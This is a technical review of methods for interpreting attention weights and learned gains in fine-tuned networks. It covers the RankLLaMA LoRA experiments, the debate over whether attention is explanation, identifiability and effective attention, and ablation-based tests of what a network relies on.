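In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) restored original weights in RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA to judge how relevant a passage is to a search query. Because LoRA stores its changes separately from the original weights, the changes are easy to switch off for one head or layer.

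Perlman and colleagues applied the attention changes either only to a chosen part of the model (the "keep" experiments) or everywhere except that part (the "omit" experiments). Both kinds of experiment included the changes to the feed-forward layers.

The test used 50 queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. The main measure, NDCG, is 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, and lower still further down the list. Fine-tuning raised NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. Keeping the attention changes in a block of six layers helped most between layers 10 and 18, raising NDCG by more than 0.4 over the original model. Omitting the changes in layers 13 to 18 did the most harm.

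Perlman and colleagues conclude that the attention changes in this middle region are enough to recover over half of the improvement. But they compare against the original model, which lacks the feed-forward changes that every "keep" experiment includes, so some of the 0.4 must be due to those. When they kept the attention changes in one layer at a time, the improvement was about the same for nearly every layer, as we would expect if the feed-forward changes caused much of it. The experiments lack a baseline with all the feed-forward changes and none of the attention changes. The comparison between regions is more reliable, because the feed-forward changes were the same throughout.

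The other half of the study is a good model for how to read attention. Perlman and colleagues did not look through the patterns for something interesting. They first chose three features from classical search theory:

- *Lexical matching*, where a token attends to a token from an identical word.
- *Rarity*, where a token attends to a word that is uncommon in the document collection.
- *Document–query interaction*, where a token in the passage attends to a token in the query. The reverse is impossible because the query comes first and the model reads from left to right.

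They then measured the share of each head's attention that went to each feature, leaving out attention to the first token, where a large amount collected regardless of the content. For example, if a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and 0.06 on tokens in the query, its score for document–query interaction is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. They averaged these scores over 1,000 relevant pairs of queries and passages, and compared the changes with the results of the "keep" and "omit" experiments:

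| Feature | Change in attention after fine-tuning | Correlation with "keep" results | Correlation with "omit" results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | Mostly lower from layer 11 onwards, higher in the last layer | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Rarity | Higher in layers 8 to 19, lower from layer 20 | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Document–query interaction | Higher in layers 8 to 22 | 0.71 | −0.68 |

A positive correlation in the "keep" column means that keeping the fine-tuning changes helped most in the blocks of layers where attention to the feature rose most. The "omit" correlations are negative because removing the changes from those blocks lowered performance most.

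The fall in lexical matching may mostly reflect tokens attending less to themselves, because the measure counts a token that attends to itself as a match. This is the easiest result to misread, since it might suggest that the model learned to ignore whether the passage contains the query's words, which would be odd for a search system. When Perlman and colleagues counted only passage tokens that attended to matching words in the query, the correlations were much stronger, at 0.92 and −0.92.

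The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. The model's 32 layers give 27 blocks of six consecutive layers, but at most five of these blocks can be chosen without overlap. Two quantities that both peak in the middle of the network will correlate strongly across such blocks even if they are unrelated. With blocks of three or four layers, the "keep" correlation for rarity fell to about 0.8.

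Encouragingly, the results partly carried over to a second version of the model, trained separately to rank whole documents. In that version, the attention changes in layers 7 to 16 were the most useful, and document–query interaction again rose in the same region. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. One way to test for causation would be to block attention from the passage to the query in the middle layers and compare the drop in performance with that from blocking an equal amount of other attention.

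The two studies from 2026 measured different things, which may explain why their findings seem to disagree. Li and colleagues measured the total change in attention in a layer and found that it mostly didn't line up with importance. Perlman and colleagues measured changes towards particular features and tested the importance of those changes, rather than of everything the layer does. They found that the changes did line up with importance. It seems plausible that much of the total change is irrelevant to the task and that a well-chosen feature filters some of it out, but one search model in two versions is not enough to be confident of this.

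### The vectors that attention multiplies

All the studies so far treat a larger attention weight as a larger contribution. However, the weight is only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A token with a high weight contributes little if its vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)‖.

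This matters for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because the vectors can change while the weights stay the same. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Weight, before and after | Vector length before | Vector length after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "not" | 0.15 | 2 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| "film" | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

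The attention pattern is identical, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. But the contribution of "not" has tripled and now exceeds the separator's. Reweighting heads can have the same effect, since doubling a head's output doesn't change the attention pattern that produced it.

The same problem affects the experiments on RankLLaMA. When Perlman and colleagues restored a layer's old attention weights, they restored the value and output matrices along with the query and key matrices. The improvement in layers 10 to 18 could therefore come partly from what the heads pass on rather than from where they attend. Restoring the query and key matrices separately from the value and output matrices would help distinguish these effects.

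Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths in pretrained BERT typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average. They also found that BERT adjusts for common words mainly through the vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06), so the weights alone would not reveal this adjustment.

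Measuring the length of the product is an easy but incomplete correction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has little effect if later layers don't use its direction. A further correction, called effective attention, accounts for differences between patterns that can't affect a head's output.

### Attention on uninformative tokens

The first token in RankLLaMA is an example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about. The weights in each row have to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. In that case, it can put the weight on a token that contributes very little.

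BERT appears to give separators a lot of attention even though they contribute little. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between separators' attention weights and vector lengths, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. When they multiplied attention weight by vector length, the separators' contribution was small despite their large share of attention. They also cite an earlier finding that changing attention to separators has little effect on BERT's predictions.

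The Arabic heads that shifted their attention towards the separator may therefore have mostly switched off for that sentence, rather than started using the separator, and the English head may have switched on. Younes could have checked this by measuring the lengths of the vectors that the heads passed on.

Perlman and colleagues excluded the sink and measured shares of the remaining attention. This is a reasonable way to find which words a head prefers, but it exaggerates the importance of heads that do very little. A head with 0.99 of its weight on the first token and 0.008 on the query scores 0.8 for document–query interaction, while a head with 0.5 on the first token and 0.3 on the query scores 0.6, even though it gives the query almost 40 times as much weight. It therefore helps to report how much attention the sink receives alongside the shares or, better still, to report the lengths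 of the products.

### Information that has already moved

By the later layers, a position no longer represents only its own token. Suppose that in one layer "film" gets half of its content from "dull", and in the next layer the last position puts all its attention weight on "film". The second layer's pattern shows no attention to "dull", even though half of what the last position receives came from that word. If fine-tuning made "film" draw on "long" instead, that pattern would stay the same, but the last position would receive content from "long" rather than "dull".

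One correction is *attention rollout*, which multiplies the patterns of successive layers to estimate how much each original token contributes. In the example, it gives "dull" a share of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Rollout is easy to calculate and compare for both models, but Širca and colleagues point out that it doesn't faithfully break down the model's prediction. It uses only the attention weights, so it has the same problems with vector lengths and sinks, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers.

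For their own models, they preferred AttnLRP, a method that works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides the credit for the prediction among that layer's inputs while keeping the total the same. This takes account of the rest of the network as well as the attention weights. AttnLRP was numerically unstable on two of the six models, so they had to use a simpler gradient-based method for those. It also shows which inputs mattered for a prediction, but not which heads carried the information.

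### Changes outside attention

Fine-tuning also changes the feed-forward layers, which attention patterns don't show directly. But a change in one feed-forward layer alters the inputs to every head above it, which can change those heads' attention patterns. A reader might then attribute the change to a head when it was learned in a lower layer.

Testing the attention changes and the feed-forward changes separately and together shows how much their effects overlap. In an invented example, a search model scores 0.20 with neither set of changes, 0.70 with only the feed-forward changes, 0.75 with only the attention changes and 0.90 with both. The attention changes add 0.55 on their own but only 0.20 when added to the feed-forward changes. These figures differ because the two sets of changes partly do the same job, so neither figure is the true contribution of attention. Reporting all four scores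 avoids having to choose between the two figures.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even with all these corrections, a pattern shows where a head attends without showing why. Part of the answer lies in the scores that the softmax turns into weights, because the model computes queries and keys from the features present at each position. If we write aₘ for the strength of feature m at the query's position and bₙ for the strength of feature n at the key's position, we can split the score into pairs (leaving aside constants and the scaling that models apply to a head's inputs):

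score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ · bₙ · Mₘₙ

Mₘₙ depends on the head's query and key weights, and describes how strongly the head responds to that pair of features.

Suppose a head links "it" to "cat" in a sentence. At "it", a "pronoun" feature has a strength of 2. At "cat", a "noun" feature has a strength of 1.5 and an "animal" feature has a strength of 1. If M is 0.8 for pronoun and noun and 0.5 for pronoun and animal, the pairs contribute 2.4 and 1.0, for a score of 3.4. Now suppose fine-tuning on texts about pets raises the "animal" feature to 3. The second pair then contributes 3.0, and the score rises to 5.4. The head attends more to "cat", although its own weights haven't changed. If M had changed instead, we would have reason to say that the head itself had learned something.

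In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing attention through interactions between features in this way. The features come from trained dictionaries, similar to those of the sparse autoencoders described earlier, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The method was not designed specifically for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A dictionary made for the original model may not be enough for that comparison, a concern raised in the earlier work on LoRA adapters, and two separate dictionaries may not have matching entries. One option is to train a single dictionary on the activations of both models.

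The softmax output depends only on the differences between attention scores. To explain why a head now attends more to "cat" than to "mat", we therefore need to find the pairs of features that changed the gap between their scores. A pair that raised both scores equally doesn't explain the change.

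## How to test whether different weights would give the same behaviour

Any interpretation of how a network adapted to a task starts from the weights that one training run happened to produce. Suppose training a network to find dogs doubled the gain on a fur filter and turned off an ear filter. We would probably conclude that the network now finds dogs by their fur. But if a second run turned off the fur filter and doubled the gain on the ear filter, and the network gave the same answers on every photograph, neither set of gains could be the only way for the network to do the task.

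This can happen when two features carry the same information. Suppose the fur and ear filters always respond with the same strength, x, and each filter in the next layer gives both of them the same weight, w. With gains g₁ and g₂, they contribute

w·g₁·x + w·g₂·x = w·x·(g₁ + g₂)

Only the sum of the gains affects the output. Gains of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all contribute 2wx on every photograph, so no test of the network's answers can distinguish them. An L1 penalty doesn't help, because the gains sum to 2 in all three cases. An L2 penalty favours (1, 1), because its squares sum to 2 and those of the other two pairs sum to 4, but that preference comes from the penalty rather than from anything about dogs.

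Different attention weights on two filters can give the same behaviour only if the filters respond alike and their onward weights are proportional. If one later filter takes input only from the fur filter and another only from the ear filter, attention weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) have different effects. If the ear filter's onward weights are all exactly twice the fur filter's, the output depends on g₁ + 2g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the attention weights on fur and ears. Both (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) bring that total to 3. An L1 penalty is half as large for (0, 1.5), but only because the frozen network already gives ears larger onward weights.

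Exact duplicates are probably rare in a real network, but larger groups of filters can make up for one another in the same way. A small change δₖ in each gain leaves a class score y unchanged, to a first approximation, if the effects cancel out:

Σₖ δₖ · ∂y/∂gₖ = 0

For the duplicate filters, the two derivatives are equal, so raising one gain and lowering the other by the same amount satisfies the equation. A researcher could compute the derivatives for many images and classes and look for combinations of changes that hardly affect any score. If a gain changes a lot in such a combination, its individual value means little. This test only covers small changes around one solution, so it could miss a very different set of gains that works just as well.

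### Retraining and comparing the gains

A more direct check is to adapt the same frozen network to the same task several times and compare the resulting gains. Each run should start from different gains and use a different random seed, which changes the order of the training images.

The starting gains matter because changing only the random seed can't reveal duplicate features. The two duplicates receive the same gradient at every step, so training changes their gains by the same amount. From (1, 1) they might reach (1.3, 1.3), but never (2.6, 0), whatever the order of the images. Ten runs that all started at 1, as Luo and colleagues' runs did, would agree perfectly on the two gains even though the task doesn't determine them. Runs that started at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) might instead end at (1.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.8), which would show that different gains can give the same behaviour.

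The comparison itself has four parts:

1. Confirm that the adapted networks behave alike, image by image. Equal accuracy isn't enough, since two networks that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of the images.
2. Compare the gains across runs, and report the range for each filter as well as an overall correlation.
3. Compare the differences with those between tasks, such as finding Chihuahuas and finding trucks. This supplies the baseline that Luo and colleagues didn't report.
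4. Where two runs behave alike but have different gains, average the gains and test the result. If the behaviour stays the same, the gains probably trade off against each other like those of the duplicates. If it gets worse, the runs have probably found separate solutions.

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) makes a similar comparison for attention. It takes the 20% of items with the most attention in each of ten runs and computes the Jaccard distance between these sets, which is the fraction of their combined items that appear in only one set. On some datasets, the attention distributions were extremely unstable. For 512 gains, the top 20% would be 102 filters. Two random selections of that size would share about 20 filters and have a distance of about 0.89. A distance of 0.6, or about 58 shared filters, would therefore be considerable agreement.

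Gains are also easier to compare than the heads of separately trained models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests whether heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times and in similar places across nine versions of the language model Pythia-14M that differ only in their random seed. Head 3 in one version needn't correspond to head 3 in another. But when we retrain gains in a frozen network, the filters stay the same, so we can compare the gain on filter 212 across runs.

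It is unclear whether anyone has published this check for gains. The closest work is from Love's group. In *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021) put 512 gains after the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They first trained a general set on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with every gain starting at 1. Starting from those trained gains, they then trained a separate set for each of 2,000 pairs of categories, using equal numbers of images from inside and outside the pair. They describe the general gains as "(locally) optimal", which rightly allows for other solutions, but they don't report any retraining from other seeds or starting values in the main text.

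Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the harder a pair was for the general network, the further its gains ended from the general ones. They infer that the optimal gains for hard pairs are the most dissimilar from the general set, because general training had suppressed the features those pairs need. That may well be true, but they measured the distance to the gains that training found. If many solutions exist, a closer one might work equally well, and training may have moved further on hard pairs because larger errors produce larger gradients.

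### The 2019 dispute over attention

The best-known argument about whether token attention weights are unique comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace studied seven text classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and identifying diabetes from hospital records, as well as question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention weights determine how much each hidden state contributes to the prediction.

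They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when they removed the word. They compared attention's ranking of the words with the rankings from these measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for texts in the negative and positive class.

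| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Removal, LSTM | Gradients, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stories requiring two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before applying attention. Its much higher correlations suggest that attention itself may not be the main problem. The LSTM has already mixed information from the surrounding words into each hidden state, much as the lower layers of a transformer do. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or word removal as the true measure of importance, but on average these two measures agreed with each other better than either did with the LSTM's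 attention.

Jain and Wallace also argued that if a prediction depends on attending to particular words, attending to different words should change it. To test this, they kept each text's hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights 100 times. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

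They also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

Here a and b are the two sets of weights, m is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JSD is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when they give weight to entirely different words. Jain and Wallace often found alternative weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the film review, one alternative attended mostly to "was" and gave the same probability of 0.01. But for patients the model identified as diabetic, changing the attention usually changed the prediction. The researchers suspect that a few highly informative words decide these cases.

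Alternative weights are easy to find because, with two classes, the prediction depends on one number, a weighted average of the scores that the model would give each hidden state alone. Suppose three words have scores of −6, −4.6 and −3. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Putting 0.53 on the first word and 0.47 on the last gives the same result, although the weight is now on different words. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 179 words. For a review of that length, the weights must sum to 1 and produce the right score, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them.

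Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the model would not produce these alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention, and the other parts learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and searched for new weights separately for each text. They didn't show that one working model could produce such weights across a whole dataset, or measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

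Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by training LSTMs that gave every word equal weight. The table shows F1, a score that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The last two columns describe a trained alternative, explained below.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Trained alternative | JSD from learned attention |
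|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Short review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

Equal weights did almost as well as learned weights on the two datasets at the bottom, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these from their later tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model could have done without attention, it is not surprising that it gives the same answer when its attention weights are shuffled.

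Next, they trained the original model with eight different random seeds. Attention was similar across seeds on the short review sentences, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights looked less remarkable.

To create a fairer alternative, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the loss was

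loss = difference in predictions − λ × KL(new attention‖old attention)

A higher λ rewards different attention more strongly. Because one set of trained weights has to work for every text, finding different attention that works is much harder than adjusting each text separately. The table shows that it was still possible on all four datasets, with little or no loss in F1. With a higher λ on the IMDB reviews, the divergence rose to 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. When λ was 0, so that training did not reward different attention, the divergence was only 0.04 to 0.10, which suggests that on these datasets training mostly had to be pushed towards very different attention.

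The last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word separately, and made it weight the words by a fixed set of attention weights. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
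| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights guided the simple network better than weights it learned for itself, so they do pick out informative words. The alternative weights were usually a poor guide. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence against treating the two sets of weights as equally good explanations.

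This is good evidence about the words but weaker evidence about the models. The alternative model may have moved information about "waste" to the position of "was" and then attended to "was". Its weights would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was", but they would still show which hidden states the alternative model uses. The test therefore favours attention that makes sense to people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A developer could also train a model's attention to mislead readers.

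Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so another explanation doesn't make it false. This seems right when the alternative is a different model, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and a true description of how one does it stays true whatever the other does. The argument is less convincing against Jain and Wallace's original experiment, which changed the attention weights inside one model and kept the hidden states the same. If the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, we can't say that it gave the answer because it attended to the original ones.

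The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights may be unlikely for the trained model and that several explanations may be plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to reveal one true, faithful explanation. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the trained alternative to question answering and sentence inference, where it didn't produce different attention. Other training methods might still produce different attention on those tasks, so this result doesn't prove that the attention is unique.

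### Which arguments apply to gains

The strongest objections to Jain and Wallace do not apply to gains. The model may be unable to compute an alternative set of attention weights, but gains are trained directly, and the network can run with any set that has no negative values. An alternative set of gains would also have to work on every image, so finding one would be stronger evidence against treating the weights as an explanation than finding alternative attention weights for a single text.

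It would make more sense to compare each gain with the effect of setting it back to 1 than with the gradient of the loss. Training should bring this gradient close to 0 for every gain above 0, because otherwise the gain would have kept changing. A correlation between gains and gradients at the end of training would therefore mostly reflect noise.

We could still run the test with equal weights by training one multiplier shared by all 512 filters instead of 512 separate gains. If that produced most of the improvement, the differences between the gains would explain little of the adaptation. The simple network that reads words one at a time has no obvious counterpart, because a filter, unlike a word, has no meaning outside its network.

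The trained alternative is perhaps the most useful test to borrow, because retraining may keep finding the same solution even when others exist. Starting from random gains g′, we could minimise

difference in predictions − λ × Σₖ (g′ₖ − gₖ)²

where g is the original set. The researcher would first have to exclude filters that never respond to the task's images. Otherwise, training could increase the distance without limit by raising gains that have no effect. If the search still found a very different set that gave the same answers, the original gains would not be unique.

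Even then, non-uniqueness would be a bigger problem for conclusions about the task than for conclusions about one particular network. With gains of (2, 0), the adapted network depends on the fur filter, and silencing it would remove the whole contribution, even though (0, 2) would have worked equally well. But we can't claim that finding dogs requires fur, or that another run would rely on it.

### Attention that can't affect the output

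In a transformer, we can calculate how much freedom the attention weights have. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights *identifiable* if the output of a head determines them uniquely. For one position, we can write the output as

output = a·T

where a is a row of n attention weights, one per token, and the rows of T are the tokens' transformed value vectors, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' formula. A change c in the weights has no effect on the output if c·T = 0.

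For example, suppose the rows of T for three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give an output of 2. Adding (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) changes the weights to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which still sum to 1 and still give an output of 2.

In BERT, the value vectors have 64 entries. The output matrix makes them longer but can't add independent information, so c·T = 0 amounts to at most 64 independent equations. Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 requires one more, that the entries of c sum to 0. For a text of 512 tokens, c has 512 entries, which leaves at least

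512 − 64 − 1 = 447

independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps every weight positive. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, though, the possible steps may be tiny. And for texts of up to 65 tokens, the head's output normally determines the weights completely.

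The figure of 447 may exaggerate the practical problem, because a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys, as Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The queries and keys also have 64 entries, so the table of scores that enters the softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues built 1,000 alternative patterns for each of a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. All the patterns required scores of a higher rank, so the head could not have produced them. But they built the patterns at random, and a deliberate search might find some that the head can produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues' proof implies, but still not reliably unique.

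They also propose a design with value vectors of 512 entries, which makes the attention weights identifiable for much longer texts. Small transformers with these value vectors and keys of the usual size were more accurate than standard ones on all ten datasets tested. Some of the improvement could come from the extra trained parameters.

For existing models, Brunner and colleagues suggest using *effective attention*, which is what remains of the weights after subtracting the part that has no effect on the output. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which also gives an output of 2. Its entries do not sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

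Effective attention is unique, but partly by convention. In the example, the head attended equally to the first and third tokens, and the third has the highest value only because its row in T is the largest. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that keeps the sum at 1, which gives each token 1/3 in the same example. Both versions produce the right output, but a reader would conclude from the first that the head favours the third token and from the second that it has no preference.

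In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested whether using effective attention would change earlier conclusions about BERT. They fine-tuned the model on five language tasks and repeated several of Kovaleva and colleagues' analyses with both standard and effective attention. On RTE, switching to effective attention reduced the share of patterns dominated by vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to special tokens, from 27.9% to 11.5%. The share of patterns with blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. Separators lost their prominence on most tasks, while BERT's classification token kept its share.

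Sun and Marasović used cosine similarity to compare effective attention before and after fine-tuning, and the earlier finding held, with the last two layers changing most. So the concentration of change near the output doesn't seem to be an artefact of attention that has no effect. But their texts had at most 128 tokens, which normally leaves no more than 64 directions for effective attention to remove. Longer texts would be a tougher test, because at 512 tokens there are 448 such directions (one more than before, because effective attention doesn't have to sum to 1).

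### Many ways to match brackets

Effective attention removes differences within a single head, but two whole networks can also do the same task with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the last bracket that is still open. Earlier researchers had found heads that attend mainly to that bracket, as we might expect.

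Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that perfect predictions at every length require the second layer to satisfy a balance condition. The contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must cancel out:

u(open) + u(close) = 0

Here u is a bracket's contribution, which is its value vector weighted by attention. The proof works by adding more and more matched pairs to a text. These pairs don't affect which bracket should close next. If the two contributions in each pair didn't fully cancel, the remainders would build up until they obscured the information about the bracket that is still open.

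The balance condition restricts contributions but allows a head to attend anywhere. In "([]", a head could give all three brackets equal attention. The contributions of "[" and "]" would cancel, leaving only "(", which is the bracket to close next. When several brackets are open, the model can use their depths to identify the last one. Wen and colleagues proved that, given suitable later computations, a transformer with uniform attention can generate these languages at any length. In practice, their models with uniform attention fitted the data with over 99% accuracy. Because the attention is uniform, plotting it would not show how such a model matches brackets.

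They also showed that ordinary training leads to varied attention patterns. They trained small transformers from 40 random starting points, using two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four, and compared their patterns on one text. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but the average squared difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. This is mildly encouraging for gains, since training them inside a frozen network also leaves much less room for variation, but we can't infer from this toy task how large the effect would be in VGG-16.

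They also prove that, conversely, two transformers that compute different functions can contain an identical weight matrix, so we can't determine which function a network computes by inspecting that matrix alone. Nor can we determine it from a list of gains without the frozen network around them.

How similar two networks seem also depends on the inputs. Wen and colleagues' models did well on texts with fewer than 28 brackets, like those in training, but much less well on texts with 400 to 500 brackets. Models that came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to do better on the long texts, and training that encouraged balance improved their accuracy. Similarly, two sets of gains could give the same answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs but different answers on blended or adversarial ones, so a comparison of retrained gains should include images unlike those used in training.

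## How to test whether the weights identify what the network uses

Suppose ten training runs all double the gain on the fur filter, and no other set of gains works as well. The network might still depend mostly on a different filter, even one whose gain stayed at 1. To find out what the network relies on, we have to change the gains and see how that affects its answers.

### Resetting a gain or removing a feature

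Setting a gain back to 1 undoes the adaptation for that filter. This tests whether the adaptation depends on the change. Setting the gain to 0 removes the filter's response altogether, which tests whether the adapted network uses the feature. The results can be completely different. In this invented example, the adapted network has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4:

| Filter | Learned gain | d′ with gain at 1 | d′ with gain at 0 | Interpretation |
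|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | The network uses this filter, and the adaptation strengthened it |
| Outline | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | The network needs this filter, but the adaptation left it alone |
| Wheel | 0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Silencing this filter was part of the adaptation |

The outline filter matters most to the network but not to the adaptation, and someone who only removed features would miss this difference. The reset is the more relevant test of the claim that gains show what an adaptation changed.

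Most research on token attention uses removal, because a token attention weight has no value that means "unchanged". The closest equivalent to a reset is restoring the pretrained model's attention, as Perlman and colleagues did with their search model.

### Testing a whole ranking

Testing one filter at a time doesn't show whether the gains as a whole put the filters in the right order. For that, we can change many filters in order of their gains:

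1. Choose images that played no part in training the gains, and record the adapted network's answers.
2. Rank the filters. For resets, rank them by how far each gain is from 1. For removals, rank them by gain times average response, since a high gain on a filter that rarely responds has little effect.
3. Reset or remove the top 5 filters, then the top 10, the top 20 and so on, and record the answers each time.
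4. Do the same in many random orders.
5. Do the same with rival rankings, such as one based on gradients and one based on the effect of changing each filter alone.

If the gains identify what matters, resetting them in the order they rank the filters should change the answers much faster than resetting them in random order, and about as fast as following the rival rankings. Beating a random order is easy when many gains are close to 1, because resetting those does almost nothing. A harder comparison would draw the random filters only from those whose gains changed noticeably.

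A test should measure how much the network's answers change as well as how much worse they get, because a filter that causes many mistakes is still one that the network uses. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that measuring the change doesn't require correct labels, since an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

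Researchers often summarise removal tests with two scores, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) credits to DeYoung and colleagues (2020). *Comprehensiveness* is the loss in performance when we remove the features that an explanation identifies. *Sufficiency* is the loss when we keep only those features. A good explanation therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score close to 0. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the features are sufficient.

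The scores are easy to adapt to gains. If S is the set of filters whose gains changed most, then

comprehensiveness = d′(learned gains) − d′(learned gains, with those in S reset to 1)

sufficiency = d′(learned gains) − d′(all gains at 1, except the learned ones in S)

Suppose adaptation raises d′ from 2.0 to 2.5, and S contains 50 filters. If resetting the gains of those 50 filters lowers d′ to 2.1, comprehensiveness is 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4. If the 50 learned gains alone give a d′ of 2.4, sufficiency is 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1. The 50 gains then account for most of the increase in d′.

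The two scores can also disagree. If the 50 gains alone gave a d′ of 2.4 but resetting them lowered d′ only to 2.45, the other gains could produce almost the same improvement. If resetting them lowered d′ to 2.1 but they gave only 2.1 alone, their effect would depend heavily on the other gains. Oikarinen and colleagues ran something close to a sufficiency test when they doubled two attention heads by hand, and those heads alone recovered only a small part of the improvement.

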